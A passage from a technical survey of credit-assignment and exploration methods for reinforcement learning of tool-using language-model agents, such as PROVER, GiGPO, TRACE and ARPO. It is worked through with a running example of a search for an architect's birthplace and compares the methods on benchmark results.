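| 1 | Searches for the library and finds the architect's name, James Reed | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 2 | Opens a page about Reed's buildings | 0.7 | +0.1 |
| 3 | Searches for "James Reed birthplace" and gets a footballer of that name | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| 4 | Opens the footballer's page | 0.2 | −0.1 |
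| 5 | Searches for more about the footballer | 0.2 | 0 |
| 6 | Answers "Leeds" | 0 | −0.2 |

One would measure the chances of success by saving the state after each turn and letting the current model continue from it many times. The changes in these chances add up to −0.5, which is the final reward of 0 minus the 0.5 expected at the start. GRPO gives all six turns an advantage of −1.

Suppose that at turn 3 the model adds the word "architect" to the query two times in three, which raises its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.9. Its average chance before choosing a query is therefore 0.7. The size and sign of the vague query's credit depend on what it is compared with. Its credit is −0.4 compared with the model's usual behaviour, which is its advantage, and −0.6 compared with the better query. Compared with guessing a town at once, which might work 5% of the time, its credit is +0.25.

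### Learned turn values

Measuring these chances at every turn of every attempt is impractical, so one family of methods trains a critic to predict them. ArCHer (2024) trains at two levels. Its critic learns from a store of past attempts to predict the final reward, given the history and the model's complete action in a turn. That prediction then serves as the turn's reward for training the language model at the level of individual tokens. According to Zhang, the two-level method learned good multi-turn behaviour in ArCHer's experiments, while ordinary PPO with a reward only at the end did not.

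AgentPRM (2025) trains a turn-level critic by temporal-difference learning, which moves each prediction towards the next one. The update adds $\alpha\delta_t$ to $V(s_t)$, where $\delta_t$ is the same temporal-difference error that PPO uses to compute advantages.

If the critic predicts 0.7 before the vague query and 0.3 after it, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 1$ and no immediate reward, the update lowers the first prediction to 0.66. The other way to get training labels is to restart the environment at each turn and run the agent to the end several times. AgentPRM reports needing one-eighth as many samples as that method.

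However, when the critic is wrong, credit can go to the wrong turn. The footballer's page looks like a good biography, so the critic may still predict 0.7 after turn 3. The vague query then gets no penalty, and the penalty falls on whichever later turn makes the prediction drop. *Turn-PPO* has the same weakness because it also relies on a critic's prediction at each turn.

### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

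GiGPO (2025), short for Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, needs no critic. It looks through a group of attempts at one task for states that occur more than once, collects the actions taken from each such state, and compares the rewards that followed. As *AdaStep* (2026) describes it, the final advantage is

$$A = A_E + \omega A_S,$$

where $A_E$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the whole attempt, $A_S$ is the result of the comparison at that state, and $\omega$ sets its weight.

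Suppose four of the eight attempts open the page about Reed's buildings. Three then use the better query and succeed, and the fourth is the failure in the table. Ignoring discounting and normalisation, the average reward from that page is 0.75, so the vague query gets an $A_S$ of −0.75 and the better ones get +0.25, which correctly favours the better query. But all eight attempts also start from the same question, where the average reward is 0.5. The failed attempt's sensible search at turn 1 therefore gets −0.5, even though the attempt failed later for another reason. Such errors should average out over many attempts, but they make each update noisy. No other attempt reaches the footballer's page, so turn 4 has nothing to be compared with.

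Agents on the same page can also have different histories. One that returns to Reed's page after reading about the footballer is in a different position from one that arrives there directly. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (CCPO; Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives more weight to attempts with similar histories. It measures similarity using a frozen language model's internal representation of the prompt and a few statistics, such as the number of steps so far and whether the agent has been there before. CCPO also estimates how much the next two steps improve the agent's prospects, so a detour in a successful attempt need not earn full credit.

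In tests with three random seeds, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CCPO reached success rates of up to 97.4% on ALFWorld and 79.4% on WebShop. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, giving all matching states equal weight lowered success by 3.7 points on ALFWorld and 2.6 on WebShop. Allowing comparisons with other steps of the same attempt lowered it by 6.3 and 19.0 points, probably because the attempt's own result then entered its baseline.

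Better comparisons can also speed up learning. GraphGPO, from *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), uses a graph to assign credit. It reached performance similar to GRPO's about 110 training steps earlier on ALFWorld and 90 earlier on WebShop.

All of this depends on states recurring. They often do in a simulated house or shop, but agents searching a large collection soon reach different states. *EG-GRPO* (2026) found that GiGPO scored below plain GRPO on two versions of XBench-DeepSearch.

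### Branching from a saved state

The most direct method is to measure the chances of success in the table. The trainer saves the environment before and after a turn, runs the current model to the end several times from each point, and compares the success rates. With eight runs from each side of turn 3, the expected difference is −0.4, but its standard error is about 0.23. So 16 extra runs may not be enough to detect even a query this harmful, and most turns change the success rate much less.

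Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the cost by testing only one part of an attempt. Their method, PROVER, works as follows:

1. A language model compares a successful attempt with failures at the same task and picks out up to four consecutive turns that may explain the success.
2. The trainer restores the states just before and just after those turns and runs the current model eight times from each.
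3. If the success rate is higher afterwards, the trainer adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of those turns.

PROVER would not penalise the vague query, because it only adds credit to successful attempts. It also skips groups in which at least half of the attempts succeed. On a slightly harder question, it might find the better query in a successful attempt and give that query an extra $0.9 - 0.7 = 0.2$ of credit.

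Ignoring negative differences also biases the credit upwards. If a turn has no effect and the model succeeds half the time either way, the turn still receives an average bonus of about 0.1 by chance.

The table gives average scores in percent on ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task, for Qwen3.5 models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. SPO-chain measures success rates at fixed points throughout successful attempts. SPO-tree generates several attempts from shared beginnings and compares the branches. CriticSearch has a language model label every action as good or bad.

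| Training | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as PROVER | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| GiGPO | 55.5 | 59.9 |
| SPO-tree | 42.4 | 60.4 |
| SPO-chain | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Choosing where to branch was essential. When Jung and colleagues branched at random turns, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.7%, no better than GRPO. The figures are averages over three evaluation runs, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

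PROVER generated 17% more text than GRPO on the search task, but each training step took 62% longer. PROVER also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which *Davinci-Tool* needs too for its preference pairs.

### Changes in the estimated chance of success

Information Gain Policy Optimization (IGPO, 2025) estimates the chance of success after each turn and rewards the change in its logarithm:

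$$c_t = \log P(\text{success}\mid h_{1:t}) - \log P(\text{success}\mid h_{1:t-1}),$$

where $h_{1:t}$ is the history up to and including turn $t$. With perfect estimates, the first five turns of the example would earn +0.18, +0.15, −0.85, −0.41 and 0. The logarithm measures relative change, so going from a 1% chance to 2% earns as much as going from 40% to 80%. A trained verifier or the language model itself supplies the estimates, and Zhang considers the need for reliable ones IGPO's main limitation.

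Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, replace the chance of success with something easier to compute. During training, the right answer is available. After each tool call, they ask how probable a frozen copy of the starting model finds that answer, given the transcript so far. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after $k$ calls, plus a small constant. The credit for the next call is

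$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}.$$

A call that halves the remaining gap receives a credit of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and one that doubles it receives −0.69. Suppose the gap for "York" starts at 4 and is 3, 2, 4, 5 and 5 after the five calls. The calls then receive credits of +0.29, +0.41, −0.69, −0.22 and 0. The intermediate gaps cancel in the sum, so the total depends only on the first and last gaps, and adding useless calls cannot raise it.

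A search may list a useful page without revealing the answer, which appears only when the model opens the page. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a share of the changes over the next few turns. This also penalizes earlier calls for later drops. With a window of two turns and no discounting, the sensible call at turn 2 gets the average of +0.41 and −0.69, which is −0.14. Their method then adds the turn credit to the GRPO advantage.

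TRACE raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard searches over a fixed collection of documents, from 7.2 to 35.6, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains are over the untrained models, so they include any improvement GRPO alone would have produced. The method needs a known, fairly short answer, and it could also give credit for a page that mentions the answer for an unrelated reason.

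### Critics with the answer or the finished attempt

A critic used only in training can have information that the agent lacks. SWEET-RL (2025) gives its critic the right answer and the rest of the attempt, while the agent sees only the ordinary history. It then uses the critic's turn scores to train the agent with a DPO-style loss. In the example, knowing that the answer is "York" gives the critic good reason to mark down turn 3, where it might otherwise take the footballer's page for progress.

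HCAPO (2026) assigns credit after the attempt is over. For each turn, a language model generates a way the attempt might have continued if the agent had acted differently. For example, it could generate the better query at turn 3, followed by a page that gives York as the birthplace. This requires no further tool calls, but the credit is only as accurate as the generated search results.

Jung and colleagues' comparison is a useful test of this family because it includes CriticSearch, which also uses the right answer and the finished attempt. CriticSearch scored 0.2 points higher than GRPO with the smaller model and 2.2 points higher with the larger. PROVER, which used the same language model only to choose which turns to test, scored 5.2 and 2.1 points higher than CriticSearch, respectively. Real continuations therefore seem to assign credit better than a model's judgment does, at least where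 the environment allows them.

Judging a turn without hindsight can give a different answer. Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ProCAP*, have a language model assess each turn from the task, up to five earlier turns and the tool's reply. It labels three things separately: whether the turn respects the task's requirements, whether it uses the available information properly, and whether it makes progress. Progress earns +0.5 and good use of information +0.3, while losing progress or misusing information costs 0.6. If progress is $p$ and use of information is $a$, the two combine as

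$$u = \max(p, a, 0) + \min(p, a, 0).$$

This counts only the best and the worst of the two labels, so a turn that both makes progress and uses information well earns 0.5 rather than 0.8. A breach of a core requirement caps the credit at −0.9, whatever else the turn achieves. The method then centres the credits within the group and adds them to GRPO's advantage.

Under these rules, the vague query at turn 3 would probably score 0, because it omits a helpful detail but contradicts nothing. Turn 4 would probably score −0.6, because the model opens a footballer's page after learning that Reed was an architect. The value changes instead place most of the loss at turn 3. It is debatable which signal is better for training, since the model had clear evidence of the mistake at turn 4.

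ProCAP averaged 50.4 across three benchmarks with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 46.3 for GRPO. With a 9-billion-parameter model, the scores were 65.1 and 55.2.

*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin et al., 2026) uses the agent's own citations instead of a separate judge. In long searches the agent already has to summarise its history from time to time, and when it does, it also cites the turns that mattered. The method then compares citations across the group. A cited turn gets extra credit if similar turns are cited only in successes, and can get an extra penalty if they are cited only in failures. The weights change the size of a turn's advantage but never its sign, so in the example turns 1 and 2 would keep their full penalty of −1, while turn 3 might get a larger one.

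On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit beat the strongest other training method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter model. The test has 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions, respectively.

### Step rewards implied by DPO

DPO on whole trajectories produces something very like turn credit as a by-product. If $Q(h,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, the turn-by-turn derivation by Xiong and colleagues gives, for the best policy $\pi^*$,

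$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)} = Q(h,a) - V(h), \qquad V(h) = \beta\log\sum_{a}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{Q(h,a)/\beta}.$$

The left side can be computed from just two probabilities, and the right side is a difference in value. Suppose the two queries at turn 3 have values of 0.9 and 0.3, the reference policy chooses the better one two times in three, and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $V$ is about 0.86, whereas the average value under the reference policy is 0.7. The better query gets a credit of +0.04 and the vague one −0.56. With a small $\beta$, each action's credit is therefore measured relative to a value close to that of the best available action.

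iStar (2025) uses this idea to train agents. It applies DPO to pairs of successful and failed attempts, reads off the log-ratio for each turn as a reward, and combines credit at the level of turns and tokens. It needs no labels for individual steps and no extra tool calls.

The formula is exact only for the ideal policy and for tools with predictable replies. A real model learns from a limited number of pairs, and the loss depends only on each attempt's total log-ratio. The model can therefore rank two attempts correctly while penalizing the wrong turn.

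### When credit discourages tool use

*Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model to score tool calls. DeepSeek-R1 first labeled each call in 10,000 search attempts for whether it was necessary and whether it was well made. Human reviewers checked 100 attempts and put the accuracy of both kinds of label at 89%. The smaller model then learned to predict a combined label, which counted a call as good only if it was both necessary and well made.

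When GRPO normalised these scores across all the calls in a group, the agent learned to make fewer calls. Later calls tend to score lower because errors build up. If the average score is 0.7 over all calls but 0.5 for third calls, a typical third call gets a negative reward after normalisation, and the agent can avoid it by stopping after two calls.

The remedy is to place each score at the end of its call and compare it only with scores for calls at the same position in other attempts, so third calls are compared with third calls. A typical third call then gets a credit of 0. Moving the scores alone isn't enough, because the harm came from the average shared across calls. The model made an average of 2.72 calls per question with this change and 2.36 with the naive version, and accuracy was 42.5% compared with 41.2%. (The caption for the call counts names PPO, but the accompanying text describes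 GRPO.) When only one attempt in a group makes a fifth call, that call gets no credit because there is nothing to compare it with.

The reward model raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points in all eight comparisons on search and maths. These gains are somewhat odd because, in GRPO, Ma and colleagues multiply the normalised call scores by 0.01, so a good call in a failed attempt still gets nearly the same advantage as the attempt as a whole. The scores can break ties between attempts with the same result, but they do little to correct the unfair penalties that motivated the method.

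Tool calls can also come off badly without any score for individual calls. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) studies a version of GRPO that averages rewards over turns, so a six-turn attempt counts for more than a four-turn one. Let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be the average number of tool-call tokens per turn in successful and failed attempts. For $M$ turns and $N$ trained tokens in total, with $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards over turns, the advantages on tool-call tokens add up to

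$$C_{\text{tool}} = \frac{M\sigma}{N}\,(m^+ - m^-).$$

If every call has 30 tokens, the failed attempt in the example has 150 call tokens over six turns. A successful attempt that uses the better query and answers at turn 4 has 90. The advantages are −0.82 for the failure and +1.22 for the success, so the sum over all call tokens is $90 \times 1.22 - 150 \times 0.82$, or about −12. Tool calls receive more penalty than reward, even though most of them were sensible.

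Longer failed attempts make this worse when the loss weights every token equally, which is one of *DAPO*'s fixes to GRPO. In the paper's experiments, equal weighting turned the total for tool calls from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches. Models also tend to retry after a failed call, which makes failed attempts even longer.

A negative total doesn't necessarily mean that training makes tool calls rarer. Once the model has started a call, lowering the advantage of every possible next token by the same amount doesn't change the average update, just as subtracting GRPO's baseline doesn't. The total matters mainly when the model decides whether to call a tool. In the experiments, the share of attempts using tools stayed roughly stable, while fewer of the calls ran successfully. This is more consistent with the model getting worse at calling tools than with it simply avoiding them.

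When the average advantage of tool-call tokens is negative, the paper's remedy, TACA, raises all their advantages just enough to bring the average to zero. It also compares attempts with and without tools, and trains the model to imitate earlier calls from successful attempts. Average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks was 4.6 points higher than with GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher for a 3-billion-parameter one. The imitation term directly addresses lost skill, so it may account for much of the gain.

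### What a comparison can identify

Zhang proves that credit can be identified by restoring a state and trying two actions from it. If both actions start from the same full state, and the same policy, turn limit, scoring rule and kind of randomness apply afterwards, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the credit as defined.

Without restoration, even unlimited data can leave the sign of the credit unknown. Suppose a log records bookings made through service A or service B. The operator who made them could see a status light that the log leaves out. The light was red half the time and green half the time, and the operator always chose A on red and B on green. Every booking succeeded. Two different worlds fit this log:

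| | Red light: A chosen | Green light: B chosen | Credit of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | A works, B would have failed | B works, A would have worked | +0.5 |
| World 2 | A works, B would have worked | B works, A would have failed | −0.5 |

Suppose that in world 1, tool call A always works and tool call B works half the time, while in world 2 the reverse is true. Both worlds produce identical logs, so a method that uses only the text, the action and the result cannot distinguish them.

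This is a serious problem when learning from other people's logs. It is less serious for fresh attempts by the model in training, because its choices depend only on its prompt and random sampling, so information outside the prompt can't influence them. But the problem returns when a method ignores part of the prompt. GiGPO groups attempts by the current page, although earlier pages may have influenced both the next action and the chance of success. CCPO reduces this error by weighting attempts by history, but isn't guaranteed to eliminate it.

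By this standard, PROVER's comparisons estimate credit directly if the restored state is complete. HCAPO's alternatives come from a model's account of the world, and the scores in TRACE, ProCAP and the tool-call reward model are proxies for credit. Zhang accepts that such scores can be useful for training but argues that researchers should check them against real continuations before calling them causal.

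### Bad decisions and missing information

A good decision can still lead to a poor result. Zhang distinguishes choosing badly despite having enough information from lacking information that no action could have supplied. An exploratory action can also be the right choice even if it finds nothing useful. Most current methods don't separate these cases.

Suppose the search collection contained no page about Reed's birthplace. No query at turn 3 could have helped, so the agent's query has about 0 credit compared with any other, yet GRPO would still give it −1. A critic that has the answer could make a subtler mistake by favouring a query that mentions York, which the agent had no way of knowing to include.

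Rewarding the change after each turn also credits or blames the model for luck, as trajectory-level DPO does when a tool's replies vary. If a sensible search raises the chance of success from 0.7 to 0.9 half the time and lowers it to 0.5 the other half, its average credit is 0. But methods such as IGPO and TRACE score only the reply that came back, so the same search sometimes earns a reward and sometimes a penalty. PROVER's derivation avoids this by assuming that the selected turns always produce the same result.

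Restoring the state doesn't fully solve this either. If service A is down, a comparison from the restored state gives negative credit to calling it, even if the agent had every reason to expect it to work. That credit correctly measures the consequences of the call in this state, but judging the decision requires an average over all the states that fit what the agent had read. A single comparison can't provide that average, though training on many fresh attempts eventually does.

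### Whether credit is the main bottleneck

Zhang calls credit assignment the core bottleneck in this kind of training. One argument for this is the survey's estimate that with 100 turns and one reward, the signal for each action is roughly 100 times worse than with a single turn. The survey later says that no universal multiplier exists, which is more defensible because the noise depends on how the actions, rewards and baseline are related as well as on the number of turns.

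The opposing view is that plain GRPO catches up as models get stronger. The table shows how many points each method gained over GRPO with a smaller and a larger model. EG-GRPO rewards steps that uncover evidence for the answer.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| EG-GRPO | +5.0 (4B) | +3.6 (30B) |
| CCPO, ALFWorld | +16.6 to +21.6 (1.5B) | +12.3 to +15.4 (7B) |
| CCPO, WebShop | +12.3 to +18.5 (1.5B) | +5.5 to +6.5 (7B) |
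| TACA | +4.6 (1.5B) | +3.6 (3B) |
| PROVER | +5.4 (2B) | +4.3 (4B) |
| GiGPO, in PROVER's tests | +1.5 (2B) | −0.2 (4B) |
| Tool-call reward model, search | +1.2 (3B) | +1.7 (7B) |
| ProCAP | +4.1 (4B) | +9.9 (9B) |

Most gains shrink as models get larger, but two grow, and only GiGPO's disappears. Some of the shrinkage comes from tests that are nearly solved. In PROVER's tests on ALFWorld, for example, GRPO alone reached 93.8% with the larger model. At 4 billion parameters, GiGPO and both versions of SPO average within half a point of plain GRPO, but the more selective methods do better. The largest model in the table has 30 billion parameters, so these results aren't strong evidence about frontier models.

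Using a larger GRPO group may be an easier way to get part of the benefit of finer credit. In *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026), a larger group raised GRPO's average score from 57.5 to 60.2, while the paper's finer credit method reached 61.7. However, the larger group was run only once, and extra attempts didn't help GRPO in PROVER's tests. In the travel-planning experiments, ARPO's extra branches didn't beat GRPO with the 7-billion-parameter model either.

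The quality of the credit matters more than how finely a method divides it. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) tried a crude rule that gave a step 1 point unless it was invalid, had no effect or repeated an earlier step with the same result. Success on validation tasks fell to 11.7%, from 32.0% with plain GRPO, as the agent spent more time looking around and checking its inventory. Replacing the rule with scores from a trained decision model, and adding GiGPO's state groups, raised success to 82.8%, about twice what GiGPO achieved alone. *RLVP* (2026) warns that naive rewards for each turn can make an agent worse, and that most learned ones become fragile once training optimises against them.

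## Exploration, and whether training adds new abilities

A policy gradient can only reinforce what the model tried, so a good strategy has to appear in some attempt before training can make it common. If a strategy appears in one attempt in a thousand, a group of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing it. Finer credit assignment can't help with a tool call that the model never makes, but a better starting model can, and so can sampling more varied attempts in each group. It is less clear whether training can add new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable.

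### Starting with or without examples

For *ReTool*, Feng and colleagues first trained the model to imitate examples. They took written solutions to maths problems, replaced the hand calculations with code and its output, and discarded any example with a wrong final answer. The model therefore began by writing ordinary text solutions in which Python did the arithmetic. After reinforcement learning, about 98% of its responses contained code, its programs were almost five times as long, and it called the interpreter earlier. The average response shrank from 10,000 tokens to 6,000. Reinforcement learning clearly moved the model away from the patterns of tool use in its examples. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) argues that imitation ties a model to such patterns, which may be true when no further training follows.

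*ToRL* skips the examples, but Li and colleagues started with base models that already specialised in maths, and 40% of the responses contained code when training began. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, 14 points above a version trained without an interpreter. The paper overstates the model's average over five tests, reporting 62.1% when the five scores average 56.1%. The lead over the best earlier tool-using model is therefore 8.7 points rather than 14.7.

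ZeroTIR, the method in *Agent RL Scaling Law*, starts from a general-purpose base model. The model's use of code dips at first, then rises as it learns to write working programs. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 50.0% on the 2024 AIME, two more problems out of 30 than *ToRL*.

A model that starts this way may never learn to use the tool well. With a limit of two calls per attempt, ZeroTIR's 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly used code and averaged 10.3% on seven maths tests, against 10.6% for a version trained without tools. With a limit of four calls, it used code regularly and averaged 16.3%. Each figure seems to come from a single run, so the higher limit may not have caused the improvement, but the second model evidently learned a useful way to use code that the first did not.

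ZeroTIR's filter may make such discoveries harder. It drops any group in which fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the attempts succeed. With 16 attempts per problem, this discards groups with one, two or three successes, the rare successes that exploration is supposed to produce. The paper also suggests that its models settled on a single call because their code is poor early in training. Attempts with several calls tend to fail at that stage, so the model learns to make one call before its code is good enough for more calls to help.

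There is no controlled comparison of the two starting points. *ReTool*'s 32-billion-parameter model scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME and the best ZeroTIR model of that size scored 56.7%, but the two used different starting models, training problems and limits on tool calls.

The content of the examples also matters. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) added behaviours such as checking intermediate results, abandoning failed approaches and working backwards from the goal to *ReTool*'s recipe. This helped two of the three models they trained. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 6.3% after fine-tuning and 10.7% after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B got worse, which the researchers link to a drop in its use of words such as "wait" and "check".

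### Branching after a tool reply

Another way to widen the search is to make more attempts where the model is unsure. Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, measured entropy during tool use and found that it jumps in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool reply, and that search results raise it more than Python output does. They treat this kind of randomness as a sign that the model has several options worth trying, whereas Xue and colleagues treated it as the start of a collapse.

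Their method, ARPO, works as follows with a budget of 16 attempts:

1. Start eight attempts from the question and record the entropy of their opening tokens.
2. After each tool reply, let the model write a few more tokens and compute how far entropy has risen above that starting level, $\Delta H$.
3. If $\alpha + \beta\,\Delta H$ exceeds a threshold, copy the transcript and continue it in several different ways. Here $\alpha$ is a base rate of branching and $\beta$ sets how much entropy matters.
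4. If any of the budget remains when these attempts finish, spend it on new attempts from the question.

Branches share their earlier tool calls, so ARPO made about half as many calls as GRPO when training a 7-billion-parameter model. Branching also assigns credit more precisely, because the effects of a good and a bad branch roughly cancel on the turns they share.

The table compares ARPO with GRPO. The first three rows are averages over ten tests of maths and factual knowledge, and the last two are scores on GAIA.

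| Model and test | GRPO | ARPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, ten tests | 50.4 | 52.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten tests | 51.1 | 55.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten tests | 56.5 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, GAIA | 32.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, GAIA | 36.9 | 43.7 |

The gains on GAIA amount to about seven questions each. The best evidence for branching itself is a test that varied how many of the 16 attempts started from the question. Performance was best with eight and fell sharply with all 16, which left no attempts for branching. Giving entropy too much weight also lowered performance, plausibly because a model can be unsure about its wording without being unsure about what to do next.

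It is less clear whether ARPO finds strategies that GRPO would miss. Dong and colleagues point out that the 14-billion-parameter model's GAIA score rises to 61.2% with five attempts per question, but any model's score rises with more attempts. The models had learned from 54,000 examples before reinforcement learning began, so ARPO started exploring from behaviour they already had. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ARPO didn't beat GRPO on travel planning.

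Copying the transcript is enough to branch a rollout that uses a search engine, but branching one that uses a booking system would also require restoring the system's records. A later method, AEPO, keeps the branching and also changes the policy update. According to *Learning When Not to Act*, AEPO preserves useful gradients on uncertain decisions and outperforms several earlier algorithms.

### Good and bad attempts on request

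Fine-tuning on good examples can make a model so predictable that every attempt in a group gets the same reward, which leaves GRPO without a gradient. *RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) deliberately varies the attempts. It first fine-tunes the model on a mixture of successful and failed runs, each labelled in the prompt with a high-reward or low-reward marker, so that the model learns to produce either kind. During reinforcement learning, each attempt in a group receives one of the markers at random, and GRPO compares all the attempts. After training, the model always gets the high-reward marker.

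The table shows accuracy in percent on BFCL's multi-turn tasks:

| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 11.25 | 0 |
| Good runs only | GRPO | 48.75 | 35.00 |
| Good runs only | GRPO with markers | 46.25 | 35.00 |
| Good and bad runs, labelled | GRPO | 73.75 | 46.25 |
| Good and bad runs, labelled | GRPO with markers | 85.00 | 48.75 |

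Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning with labelled failures. The percentages fit a test of 80 tasks, which would mean that this fine-tuning helped Qwen solve 20 more tasks and Llama nine more. Using the markers during reinforcement learning then added another nine for Qwen and two for Llama. Without the labelled fine-tuning, the model hadn't learned what the markers meant, and they didn't help.

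Zhong and colleagues explain the gain from the markers by the spread of rewards within a group. They prove that its expected variance is at least

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,d^2,$$

where $G$ is the group size, $p$ is the share of high-reward markers and $d$ is the difference in average reward between the two markers. With eight attempts, $p = 0.5$, and success rates of 95% and 15%, the variance is at least 0.14.

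But a spread of rewards is useful only if it reflects the model's choices. Suppose the model always succeeds with the high-reward marker and always fails with the low-reward one. Every attempt then gets a nonzero advantage, even though nothing the model chose affected its reward. These updates average out to roughly zero, for the same reason that GRPO can subtract a baseline. The formula therefore doesn't explain why Qwen improved. Qwen may have improved because the low-reward marker led it into situations it would otherwise avoid, and what it learned there carried over. More randomness doesn't explain the improvement, because entropy roughly halved during the best run while the reward rose.

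Their proof that ordinary GRPO can stall is also narrow, covering only a model that has learned an example so well that every attempt reproduces it. Such a model already solves the task, so the missing gradient does no harm. Stalling is harmful when every attempt in a group fails, and the markers can't help if the model fails with both of them.

### The case that training only reweights

If training depends on what the model happens to try, the starting model may set a limit on what it can learn. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

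1. Reinforcement learning changes a model only through attempts that the model itself produces.
2. A model never produces text to which it gives zero probability.
3. Training therefore only shifts probability among solutions that the base model could already write.
4. Given enough attempts, the base model should then solve every problem that the trained model solves.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) turns the first three steps into a theorem. Call the set of outputs with a nonzero probability the model's *support*. As Lin and Xu restate it, the theorem is that the trained model's support lies inside the base model's:

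$$\mathrm{supp}(\pi_\theta) \subseteq \mathrm{supp}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

This is correct but rules out very little. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so its support includes every possible text, including a correct solution to every problem that has one. A more useful notion is *empirical support*, the set of outputs whose probability is at least some threshold $\varepsilon$. Training can raise an output above that threshold even if the model never sampled it, because all outputs depend on the same parameters and an update on one question changes the answers to others.

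Reweighting can also produce what looks like a new ability, even though it only raises the probability of choices the model already makes. Suppose a task needs ten correct tool calls in a row. If the base model gets each call right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the chance of getting each call right to 95%, the model completes the task 60% of the time.

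The fourth step is a prediction, which researchers test with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts succeeded, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If a model solves a problem in two of 64 attempts, its pass@1 is 3%, its pass@8 is 24% and its pass@64 is 100%. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@$k$ in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* According to Lin and Xu's summary of the results, training improved text-only models at $k = 1$, but the base models often outperformed the trained ones at large $k$.

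This is the strongest evidence for the pessimistic view, although when $k$ is large, some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. A base model that produces a correct answer once in 256 attempts may have guessed it without solving the problem.

### What the tools add

Lin and Xu accept this limit for models that only write text, but argue that tools remove it. Their proof uses a *random oracle*, an idealised function that returns a random but fixed string of $m$ bits for each input. Suppose a solution $y$ has to include the oracle's output. A model that can call the oracle simply reads the output, whereas the same model without the tool has to guess it, so

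$$P_{\text{text}}(y) = 2^{-m}\,P_{\text{tool}}(y).$$

With $m = 20$, removing the tool makes the solution about a million times less likely. We can then choose a threshold so that the solution's probability is above it with the tool and below it without. The same argument applies to a search engine that returns a fact the model never learned.

Mathematics is a harder case, since a model could in principle work out in text whatever a program computes. Lin and Xu argue that the text can be too long to write. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code, but writing out every check would take at least ten million tokens, and responses in their experiments were limited to 16,384. For any token budget, some computations are too long for a text-only model to carry out.

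The model may still be able to solve those problems by another method. For example, adding the whole numbers from 1 to ten million one at a time would far exceed the budget, but the formula $n(n+1)/2$ gives the total in one line. The argument shows that tools make more methods practical, but experiments are needed to find out how many more problems they make solvable.

To answer this question, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use a Python interpreter on 10,000 maths problems, then compared it with the original Qwen3-8B working without tools. Each cell shows the trained model's percentage with tools, followed by the original model's percentage without them.

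| Test | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 90.2 / 83.1 | 96.7 / 90.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 91.2 / 76.1 | 96.7 / 86.7 |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 51.3 / 35.9 | 72.3 / 55.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

The untrained model never catches up, even with 256 attempts. On the AIME, the remaining gaps are only two and three problems. Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 hard competition problems, gives much stronger evidence. The model with tools solved 79 problems (15.4%) that the other model never solved, and failed on nine (1.8%) that the other model solved.

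The interpreter helped with more than long calculations. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how well each problem lends itself to a standard algorithm. Even on the problems with the lowest ratings, the model with tools led by about nine points at pass@256. This model sometimes used code to test a guess on a few cases before looking for a proof.

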